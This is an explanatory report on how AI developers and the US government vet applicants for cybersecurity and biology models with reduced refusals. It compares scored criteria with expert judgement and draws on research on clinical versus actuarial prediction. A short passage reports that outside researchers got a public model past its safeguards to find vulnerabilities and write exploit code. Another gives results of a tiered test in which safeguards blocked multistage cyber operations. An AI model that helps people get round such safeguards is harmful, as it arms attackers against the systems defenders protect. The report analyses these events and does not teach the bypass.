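# Scored criteria and expert judgement in deciding who may use powerful AI models

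## What is the difference between scoring an applicant and judging one?

Some AI developers give only vetted applicants access to their most capable models, or to versions that turn down fewer requests. They do this mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where the same help can serve a defender or an attacker. Such a scheme is called a trusted access programme, and its staff must accept or reject applicants they know little about. They can score an applicant by giving a fixed number of points for each fact on a list, adding up the points and comparing the total with a pass mark. Or a reviewer can read the whole file and decide. Psychologists, doctors, lenders and parole boards have faced the same choice for decades, and most of the vocabulary in this section comes from them.

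Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, is a self-employed security researcher who wants a model with fewer refusals so that she can analyse malware and check that patches work. OpenAI takes applications of this kind from individuals under its Daybreak programme. Its help page lists the factors it weighs (identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely) but doesn't give their weights, so the points below are also invented.

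The applicant's identity papers are in order and she signs in with a hardware key. She has held a paid account for two years without a violation. Software makers have publicly credited her with finding three vulnerabilities. Of her two clients, one has signed a letter authorising her tests and the other has only sent a friendly email. She has no employer to vouch for her. In 2021 a bug-bounty platform, a site that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, suspended her for a month for testing a server outside the agreed scope. She mentions the suspension herself and encloses a thank-you note from the server's owner.

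| Item | Points available | Petrie |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity document | 20 | 20 |
| Employer or institution vouches for the applicant | 25 | 0 |
| Public credits for vulnerability reports (5 each) | 15 | 15 |
| Signed authorisation for every system she will test | 20 | 0 |
| Account over a year old, no violations | 10 | 10 |
| Hardware security key | 10 | 10 |
| Past sanction for unauthorised testing | −10 | −10 |
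| **Total (pass mark 50)** | **100** | **45** |

Petrie falls five points short. The owner's note makes no difference because the table has no line for it. Anyone who applies the table correctly will get 45. A reviewer with the same papers might decide that the note settles the matter of the suspension, ask the second client for a signature, and approve her. A colleague might see the word "suspended" and turn her down. Both would be using holistic judgement, which means weighing all the information in their heads, without fixed weights.

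### Collecting information and combining it

Scoring and judging can use exactly the same information, so the common description of them as a contest between hard facts and human impressions is misleading. Suppose an interviewer talks to Petrie for half an hour and rates, from one to five, how well she understands the work she proposes. The rating is an impression, but a programme could still give it four points for each step on the scale and add it to the table.

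Other fields do this routinely. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes formulas for predicting violence that can combine a patient's age and prior arrests with a clinician's opinion on whether the patient is a psychopath. In mammography, a radiologist can rate what she sees in the image, and a formula then combines her ratings into a probability of cancer. The reasoning was that radiologists still saw features that computers missed, while a formula was far better at weighting each feature. In weather forecasting and much of medicine, the order was usually reversed, and a person made the final decision after seeing the formula's output.

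Where a screening procedure gets its information is a separate question from how it turns that information into a decision, and the long dispute over formulas and experts is mainly about the second question. Information is combined mechanically when a rule always gives the same result for the same inputs. Petrie's table is therefore mechanical even though it includes the interviewer's rating, and her reviewer's decision would be holistic even if every document in the file were notarised. The objection that a form can't show whether an applicant knows what she is talking about is a good reason to hold an interview, but it doesn't settle whether a person or a rule should then combine the information.

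### The range of methods

The psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished clinical from actuarial prediction in 1954. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, argue that practice no longer fits this two-way division. They split an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring each one, combining the measurements, and producing the final estimate. They sort methods by how many of these steps follow a fixed rule. Their subject is violence, but the scheme extends easily to decisions about who may use powerful AI models.

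| Method | How it works | Steps under a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical bar | One fact settles the matter | All four, for a single factor |
| Checklist | The applicant must meet every condition | All four |
| Points set by experts | Staff choose the items and points; the total meets a pass mark | All four, or three if staff may overrule the total |
| Actuarial instrument | As above, but items and weights come from recorded outcomes | All four, or three if a professional reviews the result |
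| Structured professional judgement | A reviewer rates a fixed list of factors, then judges freely | Choosing and measuring |
| Holistic judgement | A reviewer weighs everything in her head | None |

Petrie has already met a categorical bar in real life, so to speak: OpenAI does not let individuals apply for Daybreak Red, its more permissive tier, however good they are. A checklist is gentler, but it allows no trading. If signed authorisation for every system is on the list, her missing signature sinks her, and thirty credited vulnerabilities would not help. Points do allow trading, within whatever caps the designers impose. (The word "checklist" can also mean a mere reminder of what to look at. A list of that sort fixes only the first step and leaves the rest to the reader.)

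Of the six, structured professional judgement is the least familiar outside forensic psychology. Its best-known example is the HCR-20, a list of twenty risk factors for violence, each of which an assessor scores 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present. Skeem and Monahan report that the manual advises against adding up the scores, because one factor alone can justify a finding of high risk. If Petrie had boasted online of selling access to hacked networks, few reviewers would care about her hardware key. A points table could account for the boast only if its designers had anticipated it and given it enough weight.

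At the actuarial end, the developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide hold that the assessment is over once the instrument has produced its figure. They want it to replace existing practice, not supplement it. The makers of two other instruments advise a professional review afterwards, because a factor too rare to show up in the data may matter a great deal in one case. Skeem and Monahan accept this reason but warn that clinicians may find "rare" factors too often. They also knew of no research that systematically compared all the levels of structure, so the order of the table is not yet evidence of which method works best.

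### Why points set by experts are not actuarial

Somebody used their own judgement to decide that an employer is worth 25 points in Petrie's table, and to set the pass mark, even though the numbers and total make the table look scientific.

An actuarial instrument is built from cases whose outcomes are already known. Swets and colleagues describe one common way to build it. The analyst starts with the variable that best separates the two groups (here, applicants who went on to misuse a model and applicants who did not), then keeps adding whichever remaining variable contributes most beyond those already included, weighted by its contribution, until further variables add little. This procedure guards against counting the same information twice. A verified passport and a hardware key might both only identify people who are willing to do paperwork, in which case Petrie's table counts one trait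 twice. An analyst with outcome data would notice this. The analyst then tests the rule on cases that were not used to build it. With 200 mammograms, for example, the analyst could build the rule on 100 and test it on the other 100. Even a rule that passes will be less accurate for people who differ much from the original sample.

American credit law draws the same line sharply. Under the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a scoring system counts as "empirically derived" only if it is based on a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, serves the lender's legitimate business interests, uses accepted statistical methods, and is periodically revalidated. Every other system is "judgmental", so a bank with a table like Petrie's would fall into the same legal class as a bank whose loan officers go by instinct.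 As the Federal Reserve (2010) explained in testimony, lenders may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a validated system, but face tighter limits on using it in a judgmental one.

The regulation also lets a lender use someone else's scoring system, provided that the lender validates it on its own customers once it has enough of them. A system that fails this validation loses its status for that lender. The regulation doesn't bind AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to them. A developer that took its scoring weights from another field or company would need to check them against the conduct of its own applicants before anyone could call the result actuarial.

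Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "proper" when its weights best predict the outcome of interest. Points that a committee chooses are improper in this sense. They may still predict well, but nobody knows whether they do until someone has checked.

### The four outcomes

Any yes-or-no screen has four possible outcomes, two correct and two incorrect. The table follows the medical convention, in which "positive" means that the screen detected what it tests for. An access gate tests for malice, so a positive result counts against the applicant.

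| | Screen flags the applicant: no access | Screen passes the applicant: access |
|---|---|---|
| **Would misuse the model** | Correct refusal (true positive) | False acceptance (false negative) |
| **Legitimate** | False refusal (false positive) | Correct acceptance (true negative) |

If Petrie is what she appears to be, the programme was wrong to turn her away for scoring 45 points. Here, "false refusal" means wrongly turning away a person like her, not a model declining a request.

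Sensitivity is the share of malicious applicants whom the screen flags, calculated from the top row of the table. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who are malicious, calculated from the first column. People often confuse the two, which is a serious mistake because a screen may catch nine in ten malicious applicants while most of the people it flags are innocent. This tends to happen when the base rate, the share of all applicants who would misuse access, is very low.

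Errors arise because the two groups' scores overlap. In a stylised glaucoma example from Swets and colleagues, healthy eyes give pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. CREATE (2022), a homeland-security research centre at the University of Southern California, argues that dangerous and harmless people will overlap on the index of any algorithm that selects airline passengers for extra screening, however accurate it is, and that somebody has to choose a threshold. Among applicants for model access, an honest freelancer and a patient impostor could both score 45.

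### Moving the pass mark, or improving the predictor

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other without improving the predictor. In an example from mammography by Swets and colleagues, doctors follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent. They find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2 per cent, they find 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. An access programme would do the equivalent by raising its pass mark, so that milder doubts keep someone out. If the same figures applied, the programme would stop 15 more of every 100 malicious applicants and turn away 30 more of every 100 legitimate ones.

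A better predictor pulls the two groups apart. Suppose that the suspicion scores of malicious and legitimate applicants each form a bell curve of the same width, with peaks *d* standard deviations apart. Then

sensitivity = Φ(*d* + *z*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and *z* is the value below which a share equal to the false-refusal rate lies. Both mammography thresholds fit a *d* of about 1.7. They are two points on one curve. If better evidence raised *d* to 2.5, a programme could catch about 89 of every 100 malicious applicants while turning away only 10 of every 100 legitimate ones, and so do better on both errors than the 80 and 20 it started from.

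The usual measure of this separation is the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-refusal rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen malicious applicant gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the bell-curve example, the better evidence raises the AUC from about 0.88 to 0.96. Real instruments for predicting human conduct do much worse. Skeem and Monahan cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which nine tools for predicting violence all scored between 0.65 and 0.71.

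The AUC doesn't determine where the pass mark should go. That depends on the base rate and on how bad each error would be, so somebody has to weigh the harm of letting in an attacker against the harm of shutting out a defender. Legislators sometimes set the mark themselves. Virginia's statute on sexually violent predators names both the instrument and the cutoff score that a case must reach to go further. A scale can also have several marks, with more access above each, which would suit a scheme with three access tiers like Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Holistic reviewers have a pass mark too, but it is in their heads, where nobody can inspect it, and one reviewer's may be stricter than another's.

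### What a risk figure means for one person

A screen can rank applicants well and still get the size of the risk wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the people to whom it assigns a 10 per cent risk turn out to be true cases. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, points out that two models with nearly identical curves, and so nearly identical AUCs, can differ sharply in calibration. The difference matters when a decision depends on the absolute figure, such as refusing everyone whose risk exceeds 1 per cent. Petrie's 45 points are not a probability, so their calibration can't be assessed until someone finds out how often people with 45 points misuse a model. The same applies when a reviewer writes "low risk" in the file.

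Some forensic psychologists object that even a calibrated figure describes a group and gives almost no information about any individual. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margins of error around an individual's risk of violence are so wide that the prediction is "virtually meaningless". Hanson and Howard replied that the margins are wide because a person either offends or does not, so no single result can be close to a forecast of 30 per cent. They added that the argument, if it held, would invalidate every empirically based method of assessing risk. It would therefore give no reason to prefer a reviewer's judgement to a score, since that judgement also relies on experience of earlier cases.

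Skeem and Monahan side with the reply, and borrow an illustration from Grove and Meehl. A prisoner must play Russian roulette once, and may choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. He would be mad to say that the odds don't matter because he will play only once. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that group figures are irrelevant to individuals. But the prisoner knows how many rounds are in each gun, whereas the risk for an applicant with 45 points is unknown until someone counts how many applicants with that score misused their access.

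## Who decides today who may use restricted AI models, and how?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves who may use their restricted models. Each applies a few fixed entry rules and then reviews the applicants who meet them. Since June 2026 the US government has also been involved in some of these decisions. Neither company's guide for cybersecurity applicants includes points or a pass mark, so Petrie could find out what evidence to send but not how much each piece would count.

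### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

Daybreak is OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and two of its access tiers require approval. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests that the system's owner has authorised, and for controlled vulnerability research. Both tiers reduce refusals on certain publicly available models, and Red adds specialised cybersecurity models that other customers can't use.

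Some of the entry rules require no judgement. Individual applicants must be at least 18, and an enterprise's application must come from one of its administrators. The rule against individual applications for Red is less strict. OpenAI notes that some individuals may have that tier "as an exception", but doesn't explain who grants the exceptions or why.

OpenAI then reviews applicants on four stated factors: identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity. The first three bear on whether an applicant would misuse the model, and the fourth on how much good the applicant could do with it. A student with a spotless record may pose no danger but also be of little help, while the maintainer of a widely used encryption library could protect millions of people but have a record that raises more doubts. A points table would have to set how much potential benefit makes up for a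 given amount of doubt about misuse. OpenAI's reviewers have to make the same trade-off, but outsiders can't see how they do it.

This review falls somewhere between structured professional judgement and holistic judgement. OpenAI has set the factors but published no scale for rating them, although its staff may well use an internal scoring sheet. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone won't guarantee access.

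OpenAI asks businesses that apply through its *Request Daybreak Access* form for identification and details of professional use, and reserves the right to ask for more before and after it grants access. It concedes that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and relies on its other safeguards to catch some of what the vetting misses. This is sensible if those safeguards still work once OpenAI has relaxed them.

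All organisations approved for Red are eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. One reason a customer's request may fail is that its network address isn't on an approved list, which is a mechanical check done by a computer.

Blue approval has less effect on some newer models. On its own, it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol, for which a customer needs Red. OpenAI demands more trust for more capable models, even if an applicant's record stays the same.

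OpenAI vets organisations but lets them choose which of their people get reduced refusals. Its approval covers a workspace or an account, and reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular employees or projects. The organisation is largely free to choose by a fixed rule, by instinct or in order of request.

### Anthropic: from chosen partners to three tiers

Anthropic began by giving a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could look for flaws in important software (*Project Glasswing*, 7 April 2026). Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme.

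In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

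The 100 million figure measures how much harm an attack on the partner would cause, not how likely the partner or one of its employees is to misuse the model. It is a good reason to help a power company before a video-game studio. Large infrastructure operators may also be safer customers than most, but that would need separate evidence.

Applicants who could not see a rule tried to persuade the developer instead. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios adds that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous capabilities from attackers while still selling them to defenders. The company that judges an applicant can therefore earn money by approving it. This doesn't show that revenue has influenced any decision, but a published rule would make that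 influence easier to check for.

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran an earlier version of its Cyber Verification Program, which offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. One approval from that period is public. In the email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), sent on 2 September to an applicant at a firm called Fintable, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed the submission and would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work by default. (Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teams simulate a real attacker.) The approval covered one account.

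Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) had already announced plans to widen the programme. On 6 October, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing and divided the combined programme into three tiers, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
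|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
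| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test that gives some idea of how much the access tier matters. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

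Wrongly accepting an applicant to the Red Team tier could therefore do far more damage than wrongly accepting one to the Defense tier, which is a reason to spend two weeks on a Red Team application and two days on a Defense application. The result doesn't show how often Defense Access interrupts legitimate work, because the runs tested attacks and not the malware analysis the tier is meant for.

### What an applicant has to prove

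For Defense Access, Petrie would need a passport or similar document, a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie, and a description of her work, where she could explain her suspension. It's unclear whether anyone would give weight to the server owner's thank-you note. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a person or a program makes the decision at this tier.

Petrie would need a further approval to work for her two clients, because Defense Access alone covers only security work on the user's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. The simplest such approval is for a "managed service", in which the customer receives the finished work but not the model's raw output. Petrie would have to describe how her service runs and name a company officer to sign off, who could presumably be Petrie herself, since she is a freelancer.

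The Red Team tier is closest to a checklist. An in-house red team must provide evidence of its organisation's security programme, name its leader, state its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must also supply one of three items: team members with recognised certificates in offensive security, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted test report. A government team must meet the same requirements, except that it need not provide evidence of a security programme.

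Testing firms have a shorter route. A firm needs only one of these, in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws;
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams;
- a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw;
- a recognised accreditation for security testing.

A firm with none of them must show that it registered at least a year ago, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and send a recent client reference or similar document.

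If Petrie turned her practice into a company, she would fail this last route because she has no second tester. But if one recent CVE credit were in the company's name, she would have the proof required for the shorter route. On the list, that single credit counts as much as a national accreditation. This rule is crude, but it is easy to apply and easy for applicants to understand.

The organisation must also attest to security controls, including background checks, devices it manages and sign-in methods that resist phishing. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

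Anthropic adds that "matching a row doesn't guarantee approval." The checklist tells applicants what to prepare, but someone still has to decide whether to approve them. In terms of the earlier table of methods, Anthropic has fixed the factors and much of how it measures them, but not how it combines them into a decision. This resembles structured professional judgement, except that the HCR-20 gives assessors a common scale for rating each factor, and Anthropic hasn't published one.

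An applicant who fails can try again after seven days. Anthropic recommends this mainly when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence, and it lets an honest applicant who sent the wrong document fix the mistake quickly. But if reviewers differ, it also gives a weak applicant several chances, whereas a fixed rule would refuse the same papers every time. Suppose each review of a borderline file has a 30 per cent chance of approval and each reviewer starts afresh. Three attempts would then give a 66 per cent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7³), though that chance would probably be lower if reviewers could see the earlier refusals.

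In the October version of the guide, Anthropic also listed five reasons why an organisation might not get access: the nature of its work, Anthropic's ability to verify its identity, the environment in which it operates, the customers for whom the work is ultimately done, and the tier requested. A later version leaves out this list.

The third and fourth reasons are much harder to turn into a checklist than the second. Under "environment", Anthropic considered local law and regulation, and the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. A company with excellent paperwork could fail on either ground without having done anything wrong. The later guide has far more detail about certificates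 and test reports but leaves out the list of reasons. Anthropic may still apply them, but an applicant who reads only the later guide won't learn that its customers or its country might count against it.

### Biology

OpenAI vets biology customers separately. Organisations that want to use its mainline models for legitimate biological work apply through a form called *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. GPT-Rosalind, its line of models for advanced life-science research, has a different application route. The applicant for mainline access must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation and authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission.

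Checking identity and authority can be fairly routine, but deciding whether a project fits an institution's mission takes judgement, unless the reviewer interprets the mission so broadly that almost anything fits. A cancer institute that wants help with a tumour vaccine clearly fits its mission. The same institute might have an excellent reason to ask how viruses pass between animals, but someone would have to understand that reason to judge whether the request fits.

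A third part of the form depends on the applicant's word. The organisation ticks statements about its own safeguards, including channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The form doesn't specify how many ticks are enough. False information is a material breach of contract, and the customer agrees to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses its access in breach of the terms. These penalties should worry a university, which has money and a reputation to lose, much more than an impostor using a shell company with no assets. The attestations therefore probably do more to keep honest institutions careful than to catch dishonest ones.

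The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Even an applicant who satisfied every written requirement would therefore depend on OpenAI's continuing judgement.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI weighs "a range of governance and safety indicators" before granting access. It acknowledges in the same document that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers doing beneficial work, but it does not quantify that friction.

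According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can get the model through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. The page directs researchers to the programme but doesn't give its entry criteria. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't carry over to biology, or the reverse. The Cyber Verification Program, for example, leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place at every tier.

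To buy Anthropic's team plan for scientists, an applicant must be a principal investigator, or the equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit research institution. This rule is precise, but it governs who can buy a subscription for a laboratory, and a job title is much easier to verify than good intentions.

### The US government's part

In June 2026 the US government went from consulting developers to restricting their customers. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic partly lifts Fable's safeguards for Mythos users. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked export-control powers. Berker (2026) reported in *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that Lutnick cited national security threats.

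The order categorically barred people based on nationality. Anthropic said the government wanted it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on the company's staff, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The company shut off both models for every customer.

Nationality is a simple criterion that leaves no room for discretion, but a developer can apply it only if it knows the nationality of each person who uses each account, including every employee of every corporate customer.

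Two concerns reportedly led to the order. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to DIGIT, Anthropic replied that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later claimed that a new safety filter blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable was open to the public, so this episode is evidence about the safeguards and not about the vetting of applicants.

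The other concern was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If true, this would be directly relevant to how access is controlled, because only vetted partners were supposed to have the model. Engadget described it as a worry of US authorities, not as an established breach, and did not say whether such a group would have fooled a reviewer or stolen an approved customer's credentials. Better criteria could help reviewers detect deception but would do little against stolen credentials.

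On 26 June the government took on a larger role but also eased its restrictions. OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limit the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put the number at more than 100. Many of these organisations already belonged to Glasswing.

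Using the resulting list took no judgement, because all that mattered was whether a company was on it. A listed company could give Mythos 5 to its employees without an export licence, even if they weren't US citizens. Other companies remained under the licensing restrictions.

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" were in place to let certain trusted partners use the model. That explains why the government was willing to have a list, but not how a company got onto it. Operating critical infrastructure evidently helped, but it can't have been a complete rule, or at least not one that outsiders could apply, because a great many American organisations run power, water, hospital or banking systems.

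"No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded," John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, told Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers." Publishing the criteria would at least partly answer Coleman's complaint, but Altman's would remain even if the government used a perfect points table.

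Anthropic later announced that the export controls on Mythos 5 had ended. Under the October programme, however, government officials still help to review every new applicant for Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest safeguards. An applicant must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank networks, and must list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide what happens if the company and the government disagree.

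Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new approval for the models they already use, which avoids interrupting defenders' work. The least restricted tier therefore began with members whom Anthropic had chosen under the older, looser procedure, while a newcomer with the same credentials has to go through an in-depth review.

### What remains unpublished

Neither OpenAI's Daybreak guide nor Anthropic's programme guide gives the number of applicants, the share whom the company accepts, or the number of refusals that it later found to be wrong. Neither reports how many approved users went on to misuse a model or let someone else in. Without these figures, an outsider can't fill in even one cell of the table of four outcomes for any of the programmes. (Whether developers should disclose weights and pass marks, which applicants might then exploit, is a separate argument and comes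 later.)

Anthropic has disclosed more about the benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Only a limited number of partners answered the company's survey, so it believes the true impact was at least five times higher. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by the partners and Anthropic have so far been rated critical or high. These figures suggest that wrongly refusing a capable defender could leave many vulnerabilities undiscovered, but they can't show whether the organisations Anthropic turned away would have found fewer.

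The developers are in a better position than outsiders to learn from their own decisions. Anthropic normally retains data from Mythos users for 30 days, and its cybersecurity programme by default requires human review of alerts from its automated monitoring. Over time, such reviews could show which kinds of approved applicant misuse the model, and that information could be used to build an actuarial instrument. The data would be incomplete, since some organisations are exempt from data retention. It would also include nothing about how the people Anthropic refused would have behaved, because they never used the model.

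## Do formulas predict people's conduct better than experts do?

Parole boards, colleges and hospitals have records of how the people they assessed turned out, and for nearly a century researchers have used such records to test formulas and experts on the same cases. The formulas have usually been at least as accurate, but their average advantage is only a handful of decisions in every hundred. AI developers have not published comparable records and may not yet have them.

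### Burgess's parole table and Meehl's book

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess used the records of 3,000 offenders from three prisons. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, were favourable or unfavourable to success on parole. Experts had decided beforehand which facts were favourable, and every fact counted equally. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the parolees would do.

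The psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, which is the prediction that matters most for an access programme. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, whereas the tally produced a prediction for everyone. Burgess's tally was more like Petrie's table than like an instrument with fitted weights.

In 1941 a researcher named Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. It combined 30 ratings by psychiatric staff, some fairly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others highly speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Here too, the weights came from judgement. The scale was correct for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatrists who discussed the same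 patients at a conference before treatment. Grove and Meehl read the underlying figures off a graph. A gap this wide is far from typical.

Sarbin's 1943 study of college counsellors found a much smaller gap between the formula and the experts. His formula predicted first-year grades using only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had these as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but the formula accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in men's grades.

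When Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, he could find about 20 studies that compared formulas with professionals' informal judgement. He was comparing ways of combining information, not sources of information such as tests and interviews. By his count, the formulas were at least as accurate in all but one study. A year later, a critic showed that the statistics in that study were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie.

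Meehl's book is remembered for this tally, but *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, also credits him with an even-handed analysis of how clinicians reason. The tally was small, and many of its formulas were crude. The book prompted many new comparisons, which later researchers could pool.

### How large is the advantage?

William Grove and four colleagues did a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that tested both human and mechanical predictions about the health or behaviour of the same people. The formula could not have more information than the expert, and in most of the 136 studies they found, it had less. The experts included psychiatrists, social workers, parole board members and admissions committees, and the outcomes ranged from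 diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies.

Grove's team counted a study as a win only if the gap between the formulas and the experts was at least as large as that between 60 correct predictions in 100 and 50. On this standard the formulas won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 (47 per cent) were ties. In a tied study, either side could still have made several more correct predictions per hundred than the other.

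*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10 per cent. If that is a relative figure, a formula would get 66 cases in 100 right where an expert gets 60.

Grove and Meehl count ties between formulas and experts in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But they also describe a personality test that clinicians could interpret more cheaply. A commercial computer report on the test cost about $30, while most clinicians took 10 to 40 minutes and earned perhaps $30 an hour. For an access programme, adding up points would cost almost nothing, but finding out which applicants later misused the model could be expensive.

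A 2006 meta-analysis of 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, covering only mental-health practitioners, found statistical prediction somewhat more accurate overall. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, the advantage was 13 per cent. This is probably a relative increase, not 13 more correct decisions in every hundred. In a companion project on the value of experience, researchers also reported "almost a 13% increase" in accuracy, for an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. By a common conversion, an effect of that size raises the number of correct decisions in every hundred from 47 to 53, an increase of six decisions, or about 13 per cent.

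Hiring and admissions are closer to deciding who may use a model, since applicants want to be chosen and present themselves accordingly. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. It included a study only if a formula and an expert both predicted the same outcome and the formula had no information that the expert lacked. It also left out formulas whose items the researchers had picked after seeing which ones predicted the outcome.

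Their results are correlations, where 0 means that a prediction is useless and 1 that it is perfect. A correlation *r* can be turned into decisions on the assumption that predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves. The share of people whom the method places in the correct half, above or below average, is then

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The last two columns of the table apply this formula.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula's correlation | Experts' correlation | Formula: correct per 100 | Experts: correct per 100 |
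|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65 | 59 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64 | 62 |
| Success in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60 | 55 |
| Grade average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70 | 66 |
| Other academic success | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66 | 65 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe formulas as improving the prediction of job performance by more than 50 per cent, because formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with performance and experts' had 0.28. For decisions about who is above average, that difference means five or six more correct decisions per hundred.

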